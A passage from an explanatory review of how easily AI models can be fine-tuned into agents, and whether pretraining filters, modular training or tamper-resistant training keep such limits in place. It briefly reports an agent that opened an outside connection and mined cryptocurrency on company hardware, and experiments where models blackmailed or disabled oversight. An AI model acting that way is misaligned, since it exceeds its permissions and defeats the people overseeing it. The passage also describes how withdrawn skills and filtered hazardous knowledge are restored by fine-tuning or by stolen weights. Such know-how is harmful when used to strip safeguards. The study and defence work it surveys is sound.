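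A model also cannot always make good use of a scaffold it has never practised with. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) built a scaffold with only two tools, which let a model read part of a long document and pass subtasks to fresh copies of itself. Without training on it, even models that were already capable agents used it badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only occasionally, and sometimes passed on the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 delegated so much that it ran up $300 in fees on a test of 100 questions.

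### Skills outside the weights

A scaffold can also store abilities. Many agents keep notes, scripts and written instructions from earlier work, and what they can do depends on those files as well as on their weights. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an operator withdraws a skill, such as a helper script or a tool description, by deleting its official entry. Traces usually survive elsewhere, for example in old transcripts, archives or the agent's memory. In all 88 attack cases in their benchmark, the skill came back from such traces.

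The benchmark used dummy data and simulated effects, and the researchers designed the cases so that enough material remained. The result of 88 out of 88 therefore shows that this can happen, but is little evidence of how often it would. Cleaning up the traces and checking the steps that would make a skill usable again reduced the number to 10. A much more aggressive clean-up would have been impractical, because in a separate test it left the agent completing only 19% of harmless tasks that resembled the attacks, compared with 84% with no defence.

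None of this involved changing any weights. A person with stolen weights has an easier job than the attackers in the benchmark, because that person also controls the files and the defences. They can write instructions for the missing skill and give them to the model. A trained-in limit might make the model worse at using those instructions, but it can't stop anyone from supplying them.

### Agency that nobody designed

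LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the visible loop in a scaffold explicit agency, and contrasts it with implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. It traces implicit agency to the imitation of people in pretraining and the rewards of reinforcement learning in post-training. Bengio and colleagues blame the same two sources for unintended goals. If this is right, a developer who skips agentic post-training removes only the second source.

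LawZero's evidence is suggestive, but it does not separate the two. One example is an AI agent at Alibaba that opened a connection to an outside address and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency. Others come from experiments in which models resorted to blackmail or disabled their oversight when something blocked their goal. The models in those experiments had all gone through post-training, so the results don't show how a base model would behave. LawZero acknowledges that the experiments had contrived elements and that such studies may not have identified the source of the behaviour.

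Implicit agency also concerns what a model is inclined to do, while Qin and colleagues measured what it is able to do. A model could have an agent's skills without any goals of its own and still be useful to a thief, who would supply the goal. The 10% success rate before any agentic examples is therefore more relevant than the blackmail to how durable a limit on agency is. LawZero's argument matters more for a developer who hopes that leaving out agentic training will also leave out unwanted drives.

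In a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero (2026) treat each component of agency as a matter of degree. This fits the measurements better than a sharp line between agents and non-agents. "Never trained as an agent" describes what a developer did, and models that fit this description can still vary fairly widely in how agentic they are.

### Seventy-eight examples

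In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about how little fine-tuning it takes to move a model along that range. They fine-tuned an open-weight model on 78 examples, each a record of GPT-5 working with a doctoral student on a software or research task until it was finished. The records average 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total. The resulting model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research tasks. The same starting model scored 47.8% when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from an existing dataset for coding agents. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agency comes from careful selection of examples and not from their number.

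But the starting model was GLM-4.5, which its developers had built for agentic work, and it scored 45.1% on AgencyBench before training on the 78 examples. That training added 28 percentage points to the score of a model that was already an agent.

The comparison with 10,000 examples also doesn't prove that 78 good examples are as useful as 10,000 good ones. Those 10,000 examples raised the score by less than three points, and two other datasets, of 7,610 and 260 examples, lowered it to 36.7% and 29.2%, so all three were evidently a poor fit for this test.

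The 78 examples seem to have fit AgencyBench unusually well. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and Xiao and colleagues ran them in the same software environment they had used to record the examples. Their printed sample query, to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, closely matches one of the ten tasks. If that query was among the 78, the model was trained on nearly the same task as one in the test. On seven other tests of tool use, programming and scientific computing, the model's average score rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without the environment's tools, the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%.

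A smaller model in the same family, GLM-4.5-Air, doubled its score from 17.0% to 34.3%, but still finished well below where the larger model had started. If the examples themselves had contained most of the ability, the two models would probably have finished closer together. It seems more likely that the examples taught both models to make better use, in this setting, of abilities they already had.

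*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, April 2026), a follow-up, supports that reading. The team selected 752 high-quality records of agents solving Python problems and used them to fine-tune four models that could already work as agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest model rose from 26.6% to 43.4%, the next from 42.2% to 48.4%, and the two strongest by about two points each, possibly because, as the team suspects, they were already near the benchmark's ceiling. Much of the weakest model's improvement came from writing commands that ran and from finishing and submitting its work, which is also where base models fall short.

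The CodeArts team draw a more cautious conclusion than Xiao and colleagues. They say that a few good examples can elicit agentic ability if the model already has an adequate grasp of code and tool use. That condition is hard to meet for someone who starts with a model that has neither, but almost any capable assistant that a developer would bother to restrict already meets it.

### Starting from a base model

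The fairest test of whether a model can be turned into an agent starts from a base model. Wang and colleagues ran such a test incidentally, because they needed agents to try out a new training method. They fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air on successful runs by Kimi-K2, a stronger open-weight model, on a collection of 2,400 programming tasks. The fine-tuned models solved 43.0% and 35.2% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively, and its tasks typically took nearly 100 turns.

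Their new method then raised these scores to 51.2% and 42.0%. The model attempts tasks, gets a one-line hint from an expert model about each failure, tries again with the hint, and is fine-tuned on its successes. The CodeArts team also tested the version of GLM-4.5-Air that its developers had post-trained at full scale, and it scored 42.2%. The scaffolds differed, so the near tie may be partly luck. Still, an academic group with a few thousand tasks and a good teacher model roughly matched the developer's score on this benchmark.

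Either base model may have been trained on agent records. Qwen2.5 is less likely to have been, because it dates from 2024, when such records were probably less common in pretraining data. It ended up with the higher score, but the two models also differ in size and design, so little follows from the ranking.

Other groups have used far more examples. SWE-Lego contains 18,000 validated examples, Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* has 258,000, and *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used about 313,000. *mini-coder* used 400,000 to train a model with only 4 billion parameters, which had solved 4.0% of the tasks before this training.

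| Starting model | Agent records | SWE-bench Verified afterwards (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | Successful runs from a set of 2,400 tasks | 43.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5-Air, base | Successful runs from a set of 2,400 tasks | 35.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, post-trained | 752 | 43.4 | CodeArts team |
| Qwen3-32B, post-trained | 18,000 | 52.6 | SWE-Lego |
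| Qwen3-32B, post-trained | Up to 258,000 | 59.4 | Together AI |
| A 32-billion-parameter model | 313,000 | 62.2 | *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 400,000 | 26.8 | *mini-coder* |

The rows differ in models, teachers and scaffolds, so they give only a rough idea of how the score depends on the amount of data. SWE-HERO used about 17 times as many records as SWE-Lego and scored just under ten points higher. It seems that reaching about 40% takes little data and that each further gain takes much more.

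Cheap here means within reach of one person. The *mini-coder* records contain about 5.5 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through a model of 4 billion parameters takes

*6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations*

or roughly 90 hours on a single H100 chip at 40% of its peak. At $3 an hour, this is less than $300. Dettmers (2026) describes a similar scale of effort: early work took a model with 8 billion parameters from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench, and a later method adapted a model four times that size to a private collection of code in a couple of GPU-days. Producing the records costs extra, since someone has to run a capable agent hundreds of thousands of times. But SWE-Lego and CoderForge are free to download, so the next person doesn't have to pay for that.

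### A model that has never heard of computers

All of these models were trained on an enormous amount of text about software before anyone fine-tuned them. Two other models give some idea of what happens without that text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the first was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and the second was trained on modern text, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

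Fine-tuning on 100,000 records of agents repairing software turned the first model into *talkie-1930-coder*, which solved an average of 20 out of 446 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 4.48%. It is remarkable that a model trained on Edwardian prose can repair any software, but this one solves too few tasks to be useful. Thousands of examples are not always enough to produce a useful agent, so the other models must have had most of the abilities they needed before fine-tuning.

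Leaving modern text out of pretraining seems to do little to keep a model from becoming an agent. The second model reached 5.75% after similar fine-tuning, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*, and the gap between the two models' scores is barely larger than the margins of error. Both models were probably held back by their small amount of pretraining, which came to 0.7% of the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3. The much smaller *mini-coder* model, which started from Qwen3, did several times better, although it also had four times as many agent records and some earlier post-training. General competence therefore seems to determine how easily a model becomes an agent, and a developer can hardly withhold it from an assistant that is supposed to answer questions well.

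### What reinforcement learning costs

Agentic reinforcement learning costs developers much more than copying records because the model has to attempt tasks itself. Each attempt may take dozens of turns in a working copy of the relevant software, and many attempts fail and teach the model little.

Together AI has published the figures for one such run. DeepSWE-Preview started from Qwen3-32B and practised on 4,500 software tasks for six days on 64 H100 chips:

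*64 × 24 × 6 = 9,216 chip-hours*

At $3 an hour, that is about $28,000, more than 300 times the upper estimate for fine-tuning Goedel-Prover-V2. A small company would readily spend that much, though a hobbyist would hesitate. The starting model could already call tools, so this is the cost of improving an agent rather than creating one.

Commercial developers use far more computation. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, write that their company, Cognition, can now use about 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning as it used for its previous coding model. For scale, a hundred training runs like DeepSWE-Preview's would cost close to $3 million. Cognition's new model, SWE-1.6, starts from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, and an unfinished version scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software tasks.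 That version also tended to overthink and check its work excessively.

A newcomer may not have to spend such sums to catch up. SWE-HERO reached 62.2% by imitating records of stronger open-weight agents, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Those records passed on some of the benefit of the trial and error that the agents' developers had paid for. The choice of records still matters when a model has seen plenty of agentic material in pretraining. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) added such material to a base model and found that it helped under every fine-tuning recipe, but that large differences between the recipes remained.

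Sandlund found a way to train a model by imitation without limiting it to its teacher's level. Existing models handled the two-tool scaffold badly, so recordings of them would have been poor training examples. Sandlund instead had frontier models help generate synthetic problems with ideal solutions, which showed how to split up a document and combine the partial answers. After fine-tuning on these, a small version of Qwen3.6 that could process only 8,000 tokens at a time roughly matched GPT-5.4, which had the whole document in its context, on one test with documents of 40,000 tokens or more. At 160,000 tokens it was nine points behind, but with 30 questions at each length, that gap could be noise.

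This weakens one hope for durable limits. People can still teach a model an agentic skill that no available model can demonstrate, if they can work out what the right behaviour would look like and generate examples of it. Sandlund had less success with reinforcement learning. On a modest budget, the model without fine-tuning found good strategies too rarely to learn from them, and a round of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made the results worse overall.

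### From short tasks to days of work

The cost of turning a model into an agent therefore depends heavily on how much agency someone wants. A good base model needs only a small amount of fine-tuning to make valid tool calls. Training it to make software repairs that take tens of turns is also cheap, as long as it is acceptable for about half of them to fail. This requires a capable base model, downloadable records and between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

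Working reliably for days is harder. If a project consists of 20 pieces, each about as hard as a SWE-bench task, and the agent must get all of them right, an agent that succeeds at 62% of the pieces would finish the project less than once in 10,000 attempts. At 95% per piece it would finish 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. This calculation is too pessimistic, because real agents can test their work and try again, but it suggests that the last few percentage points of reliability matter more than the first forty. Developers also seem to be paying for those last points when they scale up reinforcement learning.

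It is unclear whether a newcomer would also have to pay for them. None of these experiments tested a converted base model on work that lasts for days. Qin and colleagues stopped after 30 steps, and the CodeArts team stopped after 200 turns in most of its tests. Nearly all the tasks involve software, where the agent can learn of its mistakes from automatic tests. The research assistant would get no such signal if it wrote to the wrong investigator.

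The ratio ρ, which compares the fine-tuning needed to restore an ability with the fine-tuning needed to create it, has also not been measured for agency. To measure it, someone would have to fine-tune two models on the same examples and give them the same test. One would be like the model Qin and colleagues had at the end of their second stage, with documented pretraining and no agent records. The other would be a copy that had learned to be an agent and then to refuse. The difference in how much fine-tuning they needed would show how much protection a developer gains by never teaching the skill. The results from base models suggest that this gain is small in absolute terms for short tasks, because even creating the ability takes little fine-tuning.

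## Can agentic ability be kept out of the weights from the start?

A developer who skips agentic training still gets a model with whatever agency it picked up in pretraining. To end up with less, the developer has to change the pretraining data so that the model never learns the ability. Researchers have filtered out biology, medicine and a few other subjects, and filtering held up to fine-tuning better than unlearning did. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to filter out agency, so we have to infer whether it would work, and the answer depends on why filtering works for biology.

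### Models that never read about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The tests covered factual knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The models had no instruction tuning and never acted as agents.

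The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document for terms on a blocklist that a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this check and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then identifies which of the rest are actually about the dangerous topics. Because it processes only about 8% of the documents, the classifier needs just 0.83% as much computation as the training.

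For the main stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist, removing every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of a shorter final stage, where it reduced the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. They preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous text through. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of other knowledge and abilities.

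O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal activity. The researchers ran these attacks on their own models, and others have since retested the models.

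The 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost under $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the real obstacle. The biology texts they used for the attack belong to a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

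*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes how fine-tuning can partly restore an ability kept out of a model if the missing data is public. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Two teams restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, then did the same in a weekend with the help of a coding agent, for about $760.

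The recovery was partial. Evo 2 became clearly better at predicting the viruses in its new training data. It improved less on viruses it had not seen, and that improvement may be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), although the run ended while training was still making progress. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from this result low because other public models already do better. But the result fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that a filter protects a model to the extent that the discarded data is hard to get. Data for training agents is readily available, since anyone can download hundreds of thousands of records of agents repairing software, and nobody has much reason to restrict them.

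### When the prompt supplies what the weights lack

A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

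They note that the weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. This defence doesn't apply to agency. The equivalent of the abstract would be a written procedure or a few recorded steps of an agent at work, which is roughly what Qin and colleagues gave their base models. A person with such a recording still wants a machine to do many more tasks, and a model that is good at continuing patterns can use the recording as a pattern.

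### Finer filters and larger models

Most tests of filtering have used small models by current standards, so it matters whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared discarding whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases in them.

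Both methods worked better in larger models. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the medical tokens hidden. It needed about 1/30 to match a model of the same size trained with whole documents removed.

The results for fine-tuning were less dramatic. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Compared with a model that had undergone a leading unlearning method, the model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many, but the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents and report an advantage of more than tenfold over safeguards added later. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, subjects and rival methods and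 measured success differently. But they suggest the size of the advantage depends a lot on the set-up.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a subject from the few samples that the filter misses. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, had earlier found that it picked up basic French from the sentence or two of French in some of its English training documents.

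Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding more tokens, but the model then gets worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford could at least train their classifier on clear examples, because most people would agree on whether a passage is about medicine.

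### One training run with removable parts

Filtering requires a separate training run for each version of a model, so a company that sells both an agent and an assistant without agency would have to pay for pretraining twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They tested it on children's stories, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, but not on agency.

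A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that does much of the processing. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each subject that the developer may want to remove. In the main experiments, each module was a tenth of the size of the core block. The output is a sum:

*output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …*

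Here *h* is the input to the block, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, every batch of text has a label. When a batch is about virology, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the core only with a probability that the developer chooses. When a batch is general text, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. The updates are the "gradients" in the name, and routing them means choosing which weights they can change. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the virology module. The developer can then remove the subject by switching off or deleting that module.

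Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss, or error in predicting text, falls over time. They then look up when the ordinary model was only as good as the restricted one:

*compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needs to match the restricted model's loss / steps it needs to reach its own final loss*

If the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and reached the restricted model's level on virology at step 60,000, the ratio is 0.6. An ideal method would score 0 on removed subjects and at least 1 on everything else. The compute ratio measures how much of an ability is missing and does not measure ρ, which concerns how hard that ability is to restore.

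The smallest experiment used short stories with four removable topics, such as alien encounters and deadlines. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately filtered models and with unlearning, then fine-tuned each model on 128 sequences from every removed topic.

| Compute ratio | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
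| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. But even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics excluded from their training data. Most of what appears in a story about aliens also appears in other stories, so a model can learn to predict most of it without training on stories about aliens.

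With realistic subjects and 800 million parameters, GRAM again matched filtering, and it needed a fifth of the total training compute to produce five versions of the model. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning.

They repeated the comparison, without unlearning, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell, while performance on the rest stayed close to that of the ordinary model. The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but this is partly because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. The smallest model's training data included about 2.4 million tokens on each restricted subject, and the largest model's about 250 million:

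*0.52 million / 2.4 million ≈ 22%*

*0.52 million / 250 million ≈ 0.2%*

The attack on the largest model was about a hundred times weaker relative to the original data. Roland and colleagues say they were modelling an attacker with limited means, and that much more data should bring partial recovery even in filtered models.

GRAM is also limited as a defense against weight theft, because deleting a module protects only the copies without it. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting modules before releasing open weights, but a company that sells both versions would keep the full model on its own computers. A thief who took that copy could switch the module on, and the GRAM experiments show that this restores performance on the module's subject to about the level of an ordinary model. A company that instead trains a separate filtered model has the same problem if the thief takes the unfiltered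 one.

### Knowledge, propensities and agency

Filtering does not work for everything. Other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. A model can be rude without knowing any particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues do not say whether agency is more like knowledge or a tendency.

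Agency belongs partly to each group. Some of it is precise, such as the format of a tool call or the commands that a program accepts. The rest consists of more general skills, like breaking a goal into steps, noticing that something has failed and trying another way. Examples of these skills appear in code reviews, recipes, detective stories and letters, and no list of keywords would find them all. In this respect, agency is more like the story topics than like virology, because the text that remained for the story topics still contained most of what the model needed.

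If this is right, filtering would work best on the part of agency that is easiest to restore. A filter might keep out the format of tool calls, but Chung and colleagues used just 100 examples to restore working tool calls to a specialised model. That model had once been able to call tools, so teaching the format to a model that had never been trained on it would presumably take more examples. It would still be much less work than teaching a model to plan.

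### The case for leaving out recorded agent sessions

The most practical proposal is to discard only recordings of AI agents at work. These are easy to recognise, because software produces them in a regular format, and many come from known collections. A filter would make few mistakes and remove little that an assistant needs to answer questions.

There is good evidence that including agent records in pretraining improves agentic ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, found that examples of reasoning alone were not enough for strong performance on agentic tasks, and that adding tool interactions during pretraining improved the results of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compared small models after the same fine-tuning, and one that had seen agent records late in pretraining scored over 6% better than the others on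 SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues also saw a large increase in success when they added such records, although they lengthened the training documents at the same time.

*Before They Can Solve* offers some further support, reporting that base models score close to zero on standard tests of coding agents, even with many attempts, because they cannot operate the scaffold, the software that connects them to the task. A developer could keep a model in that state only if nobody built a scaffold that was easier to use, and Qin and colleagues have already built one.

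These studies also didn't measure how much extra fine-tuning a model trained without agent records would need to catch up, which matters most for durability. The reports on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* and *Youtu-LLM* compared models with and without the records after the same later training, while the figures from Qin and colleagues come from before any post-training. If a few thousand downloadable examples are enough to catch up, leaving the records out of pretraining only shifts a small amount of work from the developer to the thief.

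### Why this may remove too little

Models become better agents even while they train on ordinary text. Qin and colleagues' model improved its success rate on software tasks by 2.2 percentage points during the last third of general pretraining, before it had trained on any records of agent sessions. In the next stage, still without such records, its share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%. So filtering out these records would not reliably keep a model from learning even the format of tool use, at least when the prompt demonstrates it.

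*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web research, supports the same conclusion. The model's developers found that fine-tuning on agent records alone produced worse agents than mixing in general instruction data, and they concluded that agentic skill relies on broad general abilities. Anyone building a good assistant would want to keep those abilities.

It is also hard to tell which of those abilities matter. *Before They Can Solve* compared ten base models with their later post-trained versions. Later success as a coding agent correlated strongly (0.83) with the base model's score on a test of completing code across several files, but negatively (−0.39) with its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions. Ten models are too few to give precise correlations, but someone filtering training data to prevent agentic ability could easily remove the wrong kind of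 code.

A filter would also miss some agent records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 10 billion tokens of these records and the filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 100 million tokens are 30 times as many as in the 78 records that Xiao and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Scattered among trillions of other tokens, they would teach the model less than a concentrated set of records at the end of training. Nobody knows how much less for agency, but GPT-2 learned some French from pages its language filter missed, which suggests that the model would still learn something.

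The model trained only on text from before 1931 is the closest thing to a test of a much stricter filter. It still learned from agent records how to repair a little software, nearly as well as its modern counterpart, but both models were too weak to show how such a filter would affect a capable model.

### Could a wider filter work?

A developer could go further and remove bug reports, tutorials and other accounts of people pursuing goals. This would remove a lot of training data, since ordinary code alone made up 15% of the tokens in the mixture that Roland and colleagues used. The labels for what to remove would also be far less reliable than for medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that even their own filter finds text *about* a subject, which is only a stand-in for text that *improves the ability*. For agency, the two kinds of text could be very different, since a story may teach planning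 without mentioning plans.

They suggest measuring directly how much each piece of text contributes to an ability, and filtering on that. In principle this suits agency well, because it requires no definition of agentic text. But if the contributions were spread thinly over the whole corpus, there would be no particular text to remove.

Rewriting training text might do less damage than discarding it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes rewriting programming pages as encyclopaedia articles, textbook passages and study notes to improve the model. This produced 200 billion tokens and preserved the technical content. A developer could use the same technique to turn a record of someone hunting for a bug into an article about the bug, keeping the facts but removing the sequence of attempts. This is untested as a way of limiting agency, and a model could still learn how to debug from text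 that explains it.

GRAM may offer the best chance because it copes better with missing labels. When Roland and colleagues withheld half of the labels in one experiment, filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless, and its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM let unlabelled text update every part of the model and still achieved a better ratio of 0.60. Roland and colleagues suspect that once labelled examples have tied a subject to a module, similar unlabelled text mostly adds to the same module. A developer could therefore label only the agent sessions and hope that what the model learns from bug reports and plans will collect in that module too. But the experiment's unlabelled virology papers came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so they were much more alike than bug reports and agent sessions are. Roland and colleagues also warn that no method may be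 able to separate abilities that overlap heavily, and they don't know whether the separation would survive post-training.

Keeping agency out is much easier when a model has a narrow purpose. Evo 2 learned from genomes, and fine-tuning it into an agent that sends emails would mean teaching it English first, so a thief who wanted such an agent would do better to download a language model. The research assistant lacks this protection because it must read questions in English and explain, step by step, how to search a registry and write to investigators. Any filter strict enough to keep it from following those steps would probably also leave it unable to explain them.

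## How can training make weights resist later fine-tuning?

A developer who can't keep an ability out of the weights can still try to make it hard to bring back. Ordinary safety training only adjusts the weights until the model behaves well, and a few more updates may be enough to make it behave badly. Tamper-resistant training also accounts for how later fine-tuning would change the weights. Researchers have tested the main methods on refusals of harmful requests and on hazardous knowledge, but not on agency.

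### A problem with two levels

Suppose the company behind the research assistant has two versions that both decline to carry out tasks, version A in 99% of tests and version B in 97%. The company then plays the thief and fine-tunes a copy of each for 50 steps. Now A declines in 5% of tests and B in 60% (the numbers are invented). Ordinary training would favour A, but a company that worries about theft should favour B. Its objective has two parts:

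*minimise over θ: L_ordinary(θ) + λ × L_resist(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ)*

*θ* is the weights the company would use, and *θ′* is the weights after the simulated attack. The first loss covers everything the model should do before anyone tampers with it. The second is low if the limit still holds after the attack, and *λ* sets how much the second loss counts. If we use failure rates as the losses, the total is 0.01 + 0.95*λ* for A and 0.03 + 0.40*λ* for B, so B has the lower total once *λ* exceeds about 0.04. The problem has two levels because the attack is also an optimisation, which starts from the weights the defender chose.

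The approach goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), whose method made it harder to fine-tune a language model to extract demographic information from text. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorted fifteen defences by their training objectives. Many simulate an attack, but they differ in how long the attack lasts and what result the defender wants at the end.

The shortest possible attack is a single step. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the simulated attacker moves the weights a small distance *ε* in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on harmful answers:

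*θ′ = θ − ε × g / ‖g‖*

where *g* is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Training then penalises the progress that this step makes. This is cheap, but a real attack takes hundreds of steps, and one step says little about where it will end up.

### TAR, step by step

The best-known method that simulates a longer attack is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and presented a revised version at a conference in 2025.

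TAR starts with a model that already has some limit, possibly a weak one. To limit hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, so that text about hazardous topics produced internal activity resembling random noise. This step alone cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge from 70.5% to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 61.6% on average.

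The tamper-resistance training then runs for 750 rounds. Each round starts with the inner attack, in which the software copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.

Next comes the outer correction. At several points along the attack, the software gives the copy hazardous text that the attack did not use, and measures the entropy of its predictions:

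*H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)*

where *p(y)* is the probability that the copy gives to the next token *y*. Entropy is highest when the copy has no idea what comes next and spreads its probability evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives *H* = log(128,256) ≈ 11.76. The software works out which weight changes would raise the copy's entropy, applies them to the original weights and discards the copy. Over many rounds, this should lead to weights from which even a fine-tuned copy can only guess.

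TAR applies the copy's correction to the original weights as an approximation. An exact calculation would have to track how each of the attack's 64 steps depends on the starting weights, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to the weights, regardless of their starting values, so a change that helps the copy should also help the original.

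A further term preserves ordinary ability:

*L_retain = prediction error on harmless text + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²*

Here *h(x)* is the model's internal activity on a harmless text *x*, and *h₀(x)* is an earlier version's activity on the same text. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted the resistance term four times as heavily as this term.

With entropy, the attacker's prediction error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. Earlier work had instead tried to make this error as large as possible, but when Tamirisa and colleagues did so, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and was low again in the later ones.

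### How well TAR worked for its developers

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps.

| Accuracy (%) | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, no defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity, a leading unlearning method | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
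| Chemical security, no defence | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These results are much better than those of unlearning, but the averages overstate the protection, because someone who holds the weights can try one attack after another and needs only one to succeed. Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, 18 left accuracy at 30% or less, but four raised it to 60% or more. Two of those four trained only a small add-on.

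When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's job. But it suggests that TAR works partly by letting the attacker damage the model.

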